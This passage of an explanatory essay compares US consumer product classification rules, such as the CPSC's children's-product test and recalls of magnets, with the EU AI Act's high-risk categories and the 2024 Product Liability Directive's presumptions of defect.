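Packaging can also turn a general-use product into a children's product. Ordinary chess is for general use, but a junior version of a board game is probably a children's product. A paper clip becomes a children's product when a company puts it in a magnet kit for children, and that company is responsible for its compliance. If a company packs a candle with a stuffed animal, the animal may be a children's product while the candle is not.

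A company can't avoid the children's class with a label alone, because the label has to fit the way people can be expected to use the product. The EU takes a similar view of AI providers whose marketing contradicts their exclusions, and a disclaimer does not settle a medical device's intended use under US law.

A general-purpose model is like the loose paper clip. If a company puts the model in a product with a button for shortlisting candidates and sells it to personnel departments, the model is unchanged, but the product is a hiring tool. As with the magnet kit, the company that gave the model this purpose would have to get the product tested. That seems fair, and it resembles the EU's rule for customers that change a system's purpose. But a paper clip is much easier to test than a model that another company trained on data nobody else has seen.

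The word "primarily" would cause problems if applied to chatbots. Under the US test, a product is probably for general use if people over 12 are at least as likely to use it as younger children. Likewise, a chatbot that people use mostly for other things would not count as a hiring tool. But if, hypothetically, it answered 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 was about choosing between job applicants, it would influence 10,000 such choices every day, more than many specialised hiring tools handle. The EU's draft guidelines avoid this problem by counting broad marketing against the provider, whereas broad appeal helps a US manufacturer keep its product out of the children's class.

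Under US consumer law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can find a product defective even when its classification misses the danger. According to Mondaq's *Not Mere Child's Play*, the test for a children's product covers foreseeable use but not misuse, while the CPSC's test for a defect includes misuse. An adult's magnet therefore doesn't become a children's product because a toddler swallows it, but the danger to toddlers can still make it defective. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent safeguard for a chatbot that stays out of the high-risk class.

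### Presumptions about proof in EU law

EU product law also uses presumptions, but mostly to settle who has to prove what. Under the 2023 General Product Safety Regulation, authorities presume that a consumer product is safe if it follows European standards that the EU has officially recognised, as far as those standards cover the risk. They can still act if the product turns out to be dangerous. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an officially recognised standard is likewise presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

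This presumption doesn't affect the system's class. A hiring tool that follows every standard is still high-risk, but its provider can more easily show that it has met its duties. In the United States, following a voluntary standard may influence the CPSC staff's view of a product but creates no presumption of safety. The list in section 15(j) instead uses standards to identify hazards, and a product that breaks one of the listed requirements counts as one.

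The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, helps the injured person instead. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume that the product is defective in any of these cases:

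- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The court also presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that the defect, the link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

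If an app gives a patient the wrong insulin dose and the company refuses to hand over its records, a court can presume that the app was defective, and the company then has to prove otherwise. The presumption helps the patient get compensation after the injury, but it doesn't determine whether the app belonged in a risky class or what testing the company had to do beforehand.

Classification can still affect the proof. If the AI Act classes a system as high-risk, its provider must meet mandatory requirements, and an injured person could probably rely on a breach of them. Those requirements don't apply to a properly exempt system, so the injured person would have no such breach to rely on. The directive would do little for a nurse rejected by a biased hiring tool, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and lost or corrupted data, but not the loss of a job.

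### Where the comparison breaks down

Section 15(j) requires that listed features be easy to observe, like a drawstring that an inspector can find by looking at a jacket. A list of visible features could cover a product with a shortlisting button, but not a general chatbot that a manager uses for the same task.

A physical product's functions are also largely fixed when someone buys it. People misuse magnets in many ways, but the commissioners could study 95 reports and know roughly what to expect from the next one. A finding about a jacket will probably hold for as long as the company makes it the same way. A chatbot's uses change after the sale, and its provider can replace the underlying model overnight, so a finding that it is safe may soon be out of date.

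Injuries from consumer products are easier to count than harms from AI, because hospitals treat children who swallow magnets, whereas rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved in the decision.

A company can correct a chatbot it hosts for all its users at once, while Zen's customers have to hear about the recall, find their magnets and ask for a refund. The company can't do this for a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, and even a quick correction doesn't help applicants whom the old version already rejected.
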